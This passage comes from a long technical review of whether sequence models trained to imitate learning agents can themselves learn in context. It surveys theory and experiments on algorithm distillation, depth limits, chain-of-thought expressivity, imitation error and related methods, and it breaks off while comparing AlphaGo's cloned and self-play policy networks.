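
Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers grows. Each layer multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, this error is about 4 per cent of the largest value after 30 layers and below 1 per cent after 44. The proof assumes that the input lists every state and its average successor, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not know. They also proved that the temporal-difference weights minimise the training loss in the limit of infinite depth. In their experiments, the same weights emerged when they trained the network on complete returns instead of temporal-difference targets, so the weights did not emerge simply because the network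 was trained with temporal-difference learning.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, used a one-layer network that runs repeatedly instead of a deeper network. At each step it reads the recorded experience and its latest weight vector, computes one temporal-difference update, and appends the new vector to its input. They proved that the error falls geometrically to a floor set by the amount of experience. Doubling the experience roughly halves the floor, but extra steps on the same experience cannot lower it. After training on 5,000 random processes with 16 steps each, the network's weights closely resembled those constructed for the proof.

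The intermediate results in this network are complete vectors of numbers, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning has to reduce each result to a token. All three papers also rely on linear attention and small test problems, and their networks were trained to predict return accurately, not by cloning. The existence proofs hold however the weights are obtained, but the experiments are evidence about what weights reinforcement learning can produce, and cloning might not produce the same ones.

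### How many updates fit into a stack of layers

In these constructions, each layer performs one update, which fits the commenter davmre's proposed limit of about $D$ updates for $D$ layers. That limit is sound for updates performed one after another.

A network of a given depth can fit fewer updates when the learner inside it is more complicated. To update an inner network with four layers, the outer network must run the inner one forwards and then trace the error backwards through it, which takes about eight operations in sequence. If each operation takes one layer, a 100-layer transformer can fit 12 updates. Some layers may also be needed for other tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues put the $x$ and $y$ of each data point into separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to pair them up.

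The outer network must also be much larger than the inner one. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that fine-tunes a smaller transformer within its own forward pass. Even with approximations that save space, the outer model has just under 2 billion parameters and the inner one 125 million, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The result shows that such a network can exist at this size, but it isn't evidence that training can produce one, because the researchers designed the mechanism themselves.

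A short procedure may, however, give the same result as a long one, so a limit on the number of updates does not necessarily limit the result. In the regression example, the answer is $w = 2$. Gradient descent closes a quarter of the remaining distance at each step and takes 17 steps to come within 1 per cent. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the error, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. The gradient at $w = 0$ is −5 and the curvature is 2.5, so a single step of 5 / 2.5 = 2 reaches the answer exactly.

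With many weights, the curvature is a matrix, and dividing by it means finding the matrix's inverse. Newton's iteration approximates the inverse $X$ of a matrix $A$ by repeating

$$X_{k+1} = X_k(2I - AX_k)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $X_0$ is the step size times $I$, the result after $k$ rounds is the same as after $2^k$ steps of gradient descent on the same data. Twenty rounds therefore do the work of about a million gradient steps.

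Trained transformers learn a modest shortcut of this sort. Von Oswald and colleagues' multi-layer networks generally outperformed plain gradient descent run for as many steps as the networks had layers. The networks had learned to shrink the inputs between steps, most strongly in the directions where the data varied most, so that a single step size suited every direction better. Gradient descent with the same correction closely matched the trained networks.

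The million updates in Byrnes's Breakout example therefore do not by themselves rule out a 100-layer network achieving the same result. The clone could skip the individual updates if it had another way to compute an equally good policy from the screens, actions and rewards in its input. Linear regression can be solved without step-by-step updates because a formula gives the answer. A deep Q-network is not linear, and no comparable formula is known for it. This is a reason to doubt that the clone could compute such a policy, but not a proof that it couldn't.

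### Constant-depth circuits and generated tokens

Complexity theory offers a more formal version of the depth limit. A threshold circuit consists of gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside this class.

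Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such a transformer therefore cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols one at a time. It also cannot decide in general whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way connections. Both conclusions depend on standard but unproven conjectures, including the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains it.

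These theorems describe a fixed network as its input grows without limit, so they do not specify how many learning steps a given transformer can perform on a given input. TC⁰ also contains problems that look serial. For example, a person might work out whether a light is on after 1,000 flips of a switch by following each flip, but a threshold circuit can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is even. So even if a learner works step by step, its result may still be computable in TC⁰.

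A transformer can compute more if it generates tokens before its answer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with $t$ such tokens it can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The tokens record the machine's state and what it has written on its tape. To simulate the next step, the transformer must find what the machine last wrote at its current tape position. Attention can look this up, but it represents positions as averages over different numbers of tokens, so the same position can appear as different fractions. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with a normalisation that cancels the denominators.

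If the number of generated tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little, if anything, to what a transformer can compute. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. A polynomial number of tokens lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues that, with finite-precision numbers, generated tokens let a constant-depth transformer solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

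Transformers can solve more problems as their chain-of-thought budget grows, without levelling off. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable budget of $r(n) \ge n$ tokens on inputs of length $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers with a budget of $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ can solve some problems that transformers with the smaller budget cannot. This holds, for example, when the budget increases from $n$ to $n^{1.01}$ tokens. The proof starts from known translations between transformers and Turing machines, which only separate budgets that are much further apart, such as $t$ and $t^9$. To narrow the gap, they padded the inputs with meaningless symbols, so that the same number of tokens was a smaller budget relative to the input length.

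All of these results concern whether a suitable network exists. The simulation of Turing machines requires an idealised form of attention and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Under those assumptions, 10,000 forward passes in a row can compute things that one pass cannot, so the number of layers alone does not determine what a model can learn by writing notes. The proofs do not establish whether a trained language model would use its tokens to build up new concepts, which is a question of learnability.

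A literal simulation would also take a great deal of computation. One step of a Turing machine changes only a few symbols, so an update to a million weights takes on the order of a million steps, and a million such updates take on the order of a trillion. The transformer would have to write about a trillion tokens, comparing each one with all the tokens before it. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely intractable in practice. A better construction could do more with each token. The network of Xie and colleagues performs a whole update in every step, but its learner is linear and its intermediate results are not words.

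### Errors that build up over a long task

Even if suitable weights exist, a clone learns only from recorded actions, and small mistakes can lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation. In situations the teacher reaches, the clone picks a different action with probability $\varepsilon$. At each step, the clone's penalty can exceed the teacher's by at most 1.

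As long as the clone has made no mistake, it is where the teacher would have been. The probability that it has made at least one mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may be somewhere that the recordings do not cover, where nothing limits its errors. In the worst case it loses 1 at every step from then on, so its expected loss over the whole task is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

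Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a clone with a given error rate $\varepsilon$ loses at most $\varepsilon T^2$ in performance over $T$ steps. For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the most the clone could lose anyway. The intermediate sum gives 50.5, and an exact calculation for a clone that errs independently at each step and never recovers gives about 37. A clone that recovered from every mistake immediately would lose only 1.

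The linear growth that Foster and colleagues found is compatible with this bound because $\varepsilon$ can depend on $T$. If the clone uses the same weights at every step, every step of a recording helps to train them, so a recording of 1,000 steps provides ten times as many examples as one of 100 steps. For a fixed number of recordings, the error rate per step can then fall in proportion to $1/T$, so that $\varepsilon T^2$ grows only in proportion to $T$. This result concerns learnability only in a limited sense, because it gives the number of recordings that suffice if training finds the weights with the lowest loss.

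A cloned learner would have difficulty meeting their conditions. Its teacher acts the same way in the same situation only if the situation includes the whole history, and even then a deep Q-network makes some moves at random. Most importantly, the clone must be able to represent the teacher exactly, which Byrnes says a transformer cannot do.

### Clones that treat their own actions as evidence

In *Shaking the Foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed another way cloned sequence models go wrong. Suppose a teacher faces two slot machines, knows which is better, and picks it nine times in ten. Each machine is the better one in half of the recordings. The clone sees the teacher's choices and the payouts, but not what the teacher knew.

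On its first turn the clone has no evidence about which machine is better, so it picks one at random, say the left one. This choice is now part of its input. In the recordings, the left machine was the better one in 90 per cent of the cases where the teacher had picked it first, so the clone now favours it 9 to 1. If it picks left again, the odds rise to 81 to 1, leaving the payouts aside, and the clone is almost certain without having learned anything about the machines.

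The payouts may be too weak to correct it. Suppose the better machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If the clone's first pull of the left machine pays nothing, the odds that left is better should fall to 2 to 3. But the clone multiplies these odds by the 9 to 1 from its own choice, and gets 6 to 1 in favour of the left machine.

If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome, the clone's predictions follow

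$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

This is correct when the teacher chose the action, but when the clone chose it, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ should be left out, because the clone's choice did not depend on the hidden fact. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, a model should treat its own actions as interventions.

The error occurs only if the teacher knows something relevant that the clone cannot see. If the teacher is a learner that starts without special knowledge of the task, and the clone sees its complete history, then the teacher's choices give no information about the machines beyond what is in the history. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is then the same for every $\theta$ and cancels out. This is an argument for training on complete learning histories rather than on recordings of experts. The argument fails when the history is too long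 for the clone's input, because the teacher then acts on lessons from a period the clone cannot see. It also fails for most written text, whose authors knew many things they did not write down.

Training on the clone's own behaviour can help in such cases. In the simplest method, the clone plays and the teacher states what it would have done at each point. If the clone has picked the left machine but the right one is better, the teacher answers "right". After many such corrections, the clone learns that its own earlier choices don't indicate which machine is better. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the history gradually reveals what the teacher knew. They proved that such methods are better able to match the teacher in the long run than training on recordings alone, which can produce clones that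 keep repeating their first actions.

These are learnability results. In practice, the clone needs an environment in which it can act during training, and the simplest method also needs a teacher who can answer questions. Engineers can query a game-playing program about new positions as often as they like, but they cannot ask most authors of a language model's training text how they would have continued a passage that the model wrote.

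Moeini and colleagues describe a related problem in their survey. Agents trained with expert demonstrations in their input often perform much worse when the input contains mediocre play instead. The survey also cites a proof that, without strong assumptions, an agent with only one trajectory in its input cannot improve on the policies that generated its training data. A learning history avoids this obstacle because it shows the clone several attempts in sequence.

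### A guarantee for cloning a learner

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved that cloning can reproduce a learning algorithm under certain conditions. The clone trains on many independent runs, each on a different task, to predict the action the teacher would take given the history so far. Under these conditions, it will then act much like the teacher on new tasks of the same kind and earn similar rewards.

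The guarantee requires that some setting of the clone's weights comes close to the teacher's action probabilities, and that training finds weights with the lowest loss on a large enough number of runs. The recorded histories must also resemble those the teacher would produce, which is automatic when the recordings are the teacher's own runs.

For three named algorithms, Lin and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist, in transformers whose attention uses a simpler function than the softmax:

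- LinUCB is for bandits in which the average payout of an option is a weighted sum of its known features. It estimates the weights by regression and picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate.
- Thompson sampling draws one plausible explanation of the payouts at random, in proportion to its current probability, and picks the option that would be best if that explanation were true.
- UCB-VI is for environments with a short list of states. It counts what has followed each action, uses the counts to plan, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

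UCB-VI is model-based, so its inclusion implies that a frozen transformer with the right weights could learn how a small environment works and plan in it, all within its activations.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that the constructed weights are overly complicated and that there is no evidence training can find them. The clone would not need those weights, since any with an equally low loss would do. But the theorem only establishes how much data is enough if training reaches such a low loss, and leaves open whether gradient descent would reach it.

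The guarantee also covers only runs no longer than the recorded ones. If the recordings stop after 1,000 steps, the theorem does not cover step 1,001, so it cannot show that a clone would keep improving beyond its recordings, as Byrnes's test requires. The three teachers are much simpler than a deep Q-network. UCB-VI, for example, needs only counts and average rewards for each state and action. The theorem applies only if the transformer can represent the teacher, and Lin and colleagues did not show that a transformer of practical size could represent one that trains a large network of its own.

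## Experiments that train a network on another agent's learning history

Lin and colleagues proved that cloning can reproduce a learning algorithm if the clone's network can represent the algorithm and trains on enough runs of it. Since 2022, several groups have tried this with small agents. They record the agents learning, train a network on the recordings, freeze its weights, and give it a task it has not seen. The frozen networks improve as they play. Researchers disagree about whether the networks have copied the teacher's way of learning or a much simpler trick that works because the tasks are so alike.

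### Algorithm distillation step by step

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the best-known method. It has four steps:

1. Draw many tasks from one family, such as finding an invisible goal in a room. Train a separate reinforcement learning agent on each task until it stops improving, and save its whole learning history.
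2. Cut the histories into stretches that each span several episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task.
3. Train a single transformer on stretches from all the histories to predict the teacher's next action.
4. Freeze the transformer and put it into a new task from the same family with an empty input. Its own observations, actions and rewards then fill the input, and once the input is full, the oldest ones drop out.

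The loss is the cloning formula with the history in place of the single situation:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the tasks, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the part of the earlier history that fits into the input. The transformer receives rewards as input but does not have to predict them.

Laskin and colleagues expected the transformer to learn to improve because the teacher plays slightly better in each stretch of its history than in the one before. To predict the next action accurately, the transformer has to infer how well the teacher has been playing and then play a little better. Earlier systems had no chance to learn this. DeepMind's multi-task agent Gato, for example, was trained on experts that had finished learning, and its input was shorter than an episode.

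The transformer was small, with four layers and 64 numbers for each token.

### Slot machines, dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot solve from its observations alone, because they do not reveal where the reward is. Episodes also had to be short enough for several to fit into the network's input. This ruled out Atari games, where one episode can last thousands of steps.

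The simplest task was a bandit problem with ten slot machines and 100 pulls. The teacher followed the upper confidence bound rule, which gives a bonus to rarely tried machines. The better machines were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 per cent of the time in the hardest test.

In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. One of the 81 squares is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. It can move in four directions or stay where it is, and an episode lasts 20 steps. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode.

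In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent earns a reward of 1 for finding an invisible key in a 9 by 9 grid and another 1 for then reaching an invisible door. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. Episodes last 50 steps and start from a random square.

The teacher in the dark rooms was A3C, an actor-critic method, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates the return. Using this estimate, the agent can become more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. Laskin and colleagues recorded 2,000 learning histories in each of these environments.

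Watermaze, the most complex task, takes its name from an experiment with rats. The agent sees colour images from inside a simulated pool and must find a hidden platform, which can be anywhere in the pool. It can use patterns on the walls to find its way back. The teacher was a variant of the deep Q-network, and the clone trained on 4,000 of its histories.

### How well the clones learned

The frozen clones improved with practice in all of these environments. Their final performance matched that of RL², a comparison network trained by reward, in the dark rooms and was within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze. Their teachers reached slightly higher final scores, but each task had a teacher with its own weights, while a single clone handled all the tasks in its family.

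Laskin and colleagues trained a second clone in the same way but only on expert play, to test whether the learning in the recordings mattered. In most environments this clone failed to explore, and its scores stayed flat or got worse. In Key-to-Door it improved slightly, because it sometimes started an episode next to the key by chance.

Laskin and colleagues also tested the two clones in Dark Room after filling their inputs with another agent's play, which ranged from almost random to almost expert. The clone of experts kept playing at roughly the level of the play in its input. The clone of learners improved from every starting level until it was nearly optimal, and it got there sooner when the play in its input was better.

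Signs of improvement appeared once the input held about one episode, but near-optimal learning required an input of two to four episodes. A recurrent network also learned in Key-to-Door, though less well than the transformer.

The clones also needed many training tasks. In Key-to-Door, clones trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. Laskin and colleagues present this as generalisation, since 1,212 is only 18 per cent of the possible tasks. But in 1,212 tasks, each of the 81 squares holds the key about 15 times and the door about 15 times, so the new tasks were mostly new pairs of familiar squares.

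### A simple rule that solves Dark Room

An agent can do well in Dark Room without a general method of learning. It only has to return to the square where it received a reward if its input contains one, and wander otherwise.

Suppose the centre is square (5, 5) and the goal is square (8, 7). In the first episode the agent wanders until it reaches the goal on step 12 and earns a reward. After this single success, its input contains the coordinates (8, 7) next to a reward of 1. In the second episode it compares these coordinates with its own, moves three squares right and two up, and stays there. If every step on the goal counts, it earns 16 points, the maximum for this task.

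Attention is well suited to this rule. A query for the most recent reward matches the token that recorded it, and that token's value contains the coordinates. The remaining layers only have to convert the difference between the agent's position and the reward's into a direction. The rule also works in Key-to-Door, where the agent returns to the places of the first and second rewards in turn. In Watermaze the agent also has to recognise places from images, but the platform still does not move.

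The length of the input fits this explanation. The input held four episodes of Key-to-Door, or 200 steps, while the test ran for 1,000 episodes, or 50,000 steps. By the end, the input covered only 0.4 per cent of the clone's history. The clone still played well because its last few episodes had been successful and it could repeat them. Earlier episodes could affect its play only through their influence on these recent ones.

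The clone also probably had too few layers to copy the teacher's updates literally. The A3C teacher's network had three layers, so each update took about six operations in sequence, while the clone had only four layers.

The failure of the clone trained on experts does not rule out the simple rule. Almost every expert episode ends in success, so the clone had almost no examples of what to do after a failure. It could lower its loss by picking a plausible goal and walking there every time. The expert also knew where the goal was, which creates the problem that Ortega and colleagues described. After a few steps to the left, the clone treats its own steps as evidence that the goal is on the left. Recordings of learners contain enough failures and wandering to teach the rule.

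The bandit results are harder to explain in this way. The clone of the upper confidence bound teacher did nearly as well as its teacher when the even-numbered machines were better, whereas a clone that had only learned which machines tend to pay out would have kept pulling the odd-numbered ones. The clone had apparently learned something close to its teacher's rule. This agrees with the result of the small recurrent network in the thread under Byrnes's essay, and both are weak evidence about rules that train large networks.

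### Why the clones learned faster than their teachers

The trained networks improved in far fewer steps than their teachers, whereas a perfect imitator would start as badly as its teacher and improve just as slowly. Laskin and colleagues count this faster improvement as a strength. The way they recorded the teachers' learning histories partly explains the speedup.

In the dark rooms, 100 copies of each teacher played at the same time and pooled what they learned, but each copy's experience went into a separate record. Each record therefore shows an agent improving much faster than it could from its own experience alone. In another experiment, a single copy of the teacher played 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks. Laskin and colleagues kept every tenth episode, so the clone saw histories of 200 episodes in which the teacher seemed to learn ten times as fast. The clone then learned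 new tasks much faster than the real teacher did.

In these cases the clone cannot have copied the teacher's updates, because its data left out most of the experience behind them. It must have found another way to get a similar improvement from the experience it did see. That is possible in a dark room, where a single reward reveals where the goal is. In a game where the teacher needed all 2,000 episodes, removing episodes from the data would leave improvements that the remaining ones could not explain.

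### Stopping the recording early

Byrnes's proposed test, which stops recording while the teacher is still improving, would distinguish copied skill from copied learning more directly. If the teachers would eventually reach 16 points and the recordings stop at 8, a clone that levels off at about 8 has copied skill, while one that climbs to 16 may have copied the learning too.

The choice of task matters because a clone can outscore its teacher without having learned how to learn. A teacher stuck at 8 points may already know where the goal is but still sometimes act at random. A clone that always takes the most likely action avoids the random moves and scores higher. Dark Room would also be a poor choice because even half-trained teachers return to rewarded squares more often than chance, so the incomplete recordings might be enough to teach that simple rule. A good test needs a task in which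 experts use strategies that are absent from the early recordings.

Laskin and colleagues did not run this test. They recorded each teacher until it converged, so the clones saw the teachers' best play, though on other tasks.

An experiment with poor teachers comes somewhat closer to testing whether clones inherit their teachers' limits. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) trained clones on Key-to-Door recordings from teachers that remained far from optimal because rewards were rare and the teachers explored badly. The clones improved on new tasks, but Ma and colleagues report that the teachers' weakness held them back. Two methods whose training included extra information, such as the correct actions, scored higher. These results are what one would expect if clones inherit their teachers' limits, but they do not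 settle the question because the experiment did not compare the clones with teachers that went on to improve.

### Learning from correct answers

Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced one of those two methods, the decision-pretrained transformer, in 2023. For each training task, the transformer receives a record of play, which can be completely random, and is trained to predict the best action for that task rather than to imitate a learner. The researchers must therefore know the best action for every training task.

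Such a network can learn to explore even if nobody shows it how. Suppose that, given the record so far, the left slot machine is three times as likely to be the better one as the right one. The transformer minimises its loss by giving "left" a probability of 75 per cent. If it draws its action from these probabilities, it tries the right machine one time in four, and each payout enters its input and refines the next prediction. This method is called Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling.

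In theory, a large enough decision-pretrained transformer with unlimited data performs posterior sampling. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested trained ones for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

The first concerns which facts affect the transformer's choices. In a bandit whose payouts follow a bell curve of known width, the number of pulls and the total payout contain all the useful information about a machine, so the order of the payouts should make no difference. Chen and colleagues sorted each record by payout, or replaced the individual payouts with others that had the same average. They compared the transformer's action probabilities before and after, across 5,000 bandits at a time.

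The other property is that an agent should not expect its probabilities to shift in a particular direction. If it now gives the left machine a probability of 60 per cent and simulates many possible futures, its later probabilities for that machine must average 60 per cent. If they average 70, its current probability is too low given what it already knows. The original transformer cannot simulate futures because it predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards.

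The original transformer and both variants failed every test of the first property, on three kinds of bandit and with records of 25 to 500 pulls. The variants also failed all but two of the tests with imagined futures. When Chen and colleagues changed the network so that it had no information about the order of its input, sorting the record no longer made a difference, but replacing the payouts still did.

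One variant is close to algorithm distillation, because it trained on runs of Thompson sampling and learned to predict each next action and reward. On the bell-curve bandits, it performed almost as well as its teacher but failed the tests. A clone can therefore nearly match a learner's scores without following the same rule. The tests are less useful for judging how far the rules differ, because 5,000 samples are enough to clearly detect even a small consistent difference.

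Ma and colleagues argue that algorithm distillation itself is a kind of posterior sampling. If $x$ is the history and $M$ ranges over the possible tasks, an ideal clone follows

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, M)$$

The clone computes how probable each task is and uses those probabilities to mix the actions the teacher would take in each one. The equation is correct, but it is not very informative for a teacher that knows only its own history. As in the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, such a teacher's choices add no information about the task, so the sum reduces to the teacher's own rule.

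Guessing the task helps the clone when the teacher has learned from experience missing from the clone's input. This happens when the input holds only the last few episodes, the record keeps only every tenth episode, or the teacher pooled its experience with 99 copies. The teacher's actions then contain hints about the task. So the short inputs and thinned records that make algorithm distillation practical also lead the clone to rely less on copying a learning rule and more on recognising a familiar task.

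### Longer memories

The obvious remedy is a longer memory, but doubling a transformer's input roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Two groups replaced the long input with a fixed-size state. Their networks are relevant to davmre's suggestion that a network with a recurrent state might copy a learning rule and keep applying it.

The recurrent algorithm distillation of Ma and colleagues, published in September 2026, uses two transformers. One chooses actions from the recent steps and a small set of memory tokens. When the store of recent steps is full, the other compresses it, together with the old memory, into new candidate tokens. A gate then decides, for each number in the memory, how much of the old value to keep:

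$$z \leftarrow (1-g)\odot z + g\odot(c+\delta)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the memory, $c$ the candidate, $\delta$ a learned correction, and $g$ a set of numbers between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.1 at some position, the memory keeps 90 per cent of the old number there. The most recent steps stay in the input in full.

To test memory, Ma and colleagues interrupted a bandit after 50 pulls with meaningless steps, then let the agent pull another 50 times. The interruption lasted 50 steps in training, and the tests also used 100 and 200. An ordinary clone with a short input forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. A clone whose input was longer than the whole training run handled 50 steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. The recurrent clone matched the upper confidence bound teacher at both longer lengths.

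This shows that cloning can produce a state that survives longer gaps than those in the training data. However, the state did not have to keep learning during the gap, and it had little information to preserve. The recurrent clone also beat ordinary algorithm distillation in Dark Room and Key-to-Door, and generally matched or beat it in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks while using about 7 per cent as much computation per action. Ma and colleagues call training stability a key limitation, because errors have to travel back through a long series of memory updates.

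Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, used Mamba, an existing recurrent architecture. In simplified form, it updates a state $h$ with each new input $x$ and reads its output $y$ from the state:

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k$$

The computation required grows only in proportion to the length of the history, so Beaussant and Mounsif could train on inputs ranging from a few episodes to entire learning histories. They first thinned the histories, as Laskin and colleagues had done. They used four simulated robots: an arm that had to reach an unknown point, another arm that had to push a cylinder to an unknown place, a two-dimensional cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed, and a four-legged robot that had to run in an unknown direction. Episodes lasted from 50 to 200 steps.

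Mamba outperformed a transformer of the same size on tasks not used in training, with all four robots. The difference was small for the reaching arm and the cheetah and larger for the other two. Beaussant and Mounsif also report that longer inputs can improve the results, and that harder tasks seem to need them.

These robots are much harder to control than a dot in a dark room, but the clone learns how to control them during training. During use, it only has to find out a speed, a direction, or one or two positions. The results show that clones can search for such hidden facts in more realistic settings, but they do not show a clone acquiring a skill that its training lacked.

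### Imitating improvement that involved no learning

Noise distillation, which Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need a teacher that learns. It starts with an agent that already plays well and adds random actions to its play, gradually reducing their number, so that the resulting record looks like a learning history. Zisman and colleagues reported that networks trained to imitate such records also improve over the course of their input.

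A clone that improves after training on a faked learning history has learned that play gets better as the record goes on, and what good play looks like for each pattern of rewards. It cannot have copied the teacher's learning rule, because there was none. Improvement after algorithm distillation therefore does not by itself show that the network has copied a learning rule.

Histories faked by adding noise do not always work as well as real ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with walls, doors and objects. On new layouts of two maze tasks, algorithm distillation averaged 0.93 and 0.87, while the noise-based version averaged 0.15 and 0.14. On a task with a blocked and locked door, the scores were 0.91 and 0.22. The real histories therefore contained something useful that the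 added noise did not reproduce, which could be a learning rule or just a wider variety of realistic mistakes and recoveries. Because the paper proposes its own method, the comparison may not show noise distillation at its best.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly concerned that clones of real learners can suddenly get worse as they play. They suspect that a few episodes contain too little reward information to show reliably which actions were good. To address this, they train the clone to predict how well it will do, based on its history, and feed the prediction back into its input after every step. The training labels are the scores the teacher was achieving at the same stage of its learning.

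The additional signal raised the average score on the two maze tasks to 0.95 and 0.90. These gains are small, but scores also dropped less often. Zhang and colleagues interpret a clone's changing activations as "fast weights" updated by reinforcement learning within the input. They call this a working interpretation, not a formal equivalence. The commenter Alex similarly compared the KV cache to updated weights.

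### Test tasks unlike the training tasks

In all the experiments so far, the new tasks belong to the same family as the training tasks. The simple-rule explanation becomes less plausible if a clone can learn a different kind of task, because a rule such as "return to the rewarded square" would be useless there.

In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch and colleagues took learning histories from a single task and scrambled them into many versions. Each version mixes the observations in its own random way and swaps the meanings of the actions. A clone trained on these histories cannot memorise that action 3 means "left" if it means something else in every version, so it has to work out from the history what each action does. Kirsch and colleagues then tested the clone on other simple control tasks.

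One of their graphs is evidence that a clone learned faster than its teacher, but not that it got further, so it does not establish a pass in the cut-off test. Over the 31 episodes plotted, the teacher does little better than chance while the clone climbs to high scores. But a clone could hardly have learned to improve from a teacher that did not, so the recordings must have run past the end of the graph. The clones trained on thinned histories, and a version that keeps every eighth episode needs a teacher that has played eight times as long. The clone had therefore probably seen much better play than the graph shows.

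The results on other control tasks are more relevant but hard to interpret. The teacher used for comparison performs poorly, which makes the clone look good, and it is unclear what a random policy would have scored.

OmniRL, a later system, trains on many randomly generated environments instead of scrambled versions of one. It reportedly adapts to standard test problems that were not part of its training, provided they have a limited set of situations and actions. Its scores are no higher than those of a competent reinforcement learning agent trained on each problem separately. Its adaptation is better evidence for a general learning procedure than any of the dark room results, since the test problems were not new versions of a single task. The results do not show whether the procedure would still work on problems that take millions of steps to master.

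### Networks trained by reward to learn in context

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a recurrent network trained on reward instead of recordings. It plays several episodes of the same task in a row without clearing its state, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to maximise the total reward across them. Exploring in the first episode loses some reward but can lead to more in later ones, so the network learns to explore. After training, it can adapt to a new task through its state alone, with its weights fixed.

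Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps and used its final scores as an approximate upper limit for their clones. RL² trained on series of 10 episodes in the dark rooms and 30 in Watermaze. The clones came close to its scores, so cloning did little to limit performance on such tasks. The comparison cannot show how well either kind of network could do on a task that takes thousands of episodes to learn.

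The bandit experiment showed the clearest difference between the two training signals. RL² learned well when odd-numbered machines were usually better, but failed when even-numbered ones were. A likely reason is that it was trained to maximize reward on the training tasks, where favoring odd-numbered machines increased reward. The upper confidence bound teacher does not favor machines by number, and its clone was not trained on a reward that would have encouraged it to do so.

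Training on reward has an advantage when the teacher is weak. RL² has no teacher, so it doesn't inherit a teacher's limits, and it can discover a way of exploring that no recording contains. During training, each discovery also changes its weights. Once the weights are frozen, RL² has to fit anything it learns about a new task into its state, just as a recurrent clone does.

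## Game-playing systems trained from human games and from self-play

Laskin and colleagues' clones learned small tasks that differed mainly in where a reward was hidden. Go, chess and StarCraft take people years to master, and researchers have trained networks to play them both by copying recorded games and by reinforcement learning. Most comparisons of the two kinds of player date from 2016 to 2024, and the two often shared the same network design. Almost all the comparisons used players whose training had ended, so they measure how well a clone can play rather than whether it can keep learning.

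### AlphaGo's two policy networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go on a full-sized 19 by 19 board. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first used cloning, training a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. The network correctly predicted 57.0 per cent of moves in unseen positions, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program from another group.

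They then copied the weights into a second network and continued training it by reinforcement learning. This network played against earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The update rules for the two networks differ by a single factor:

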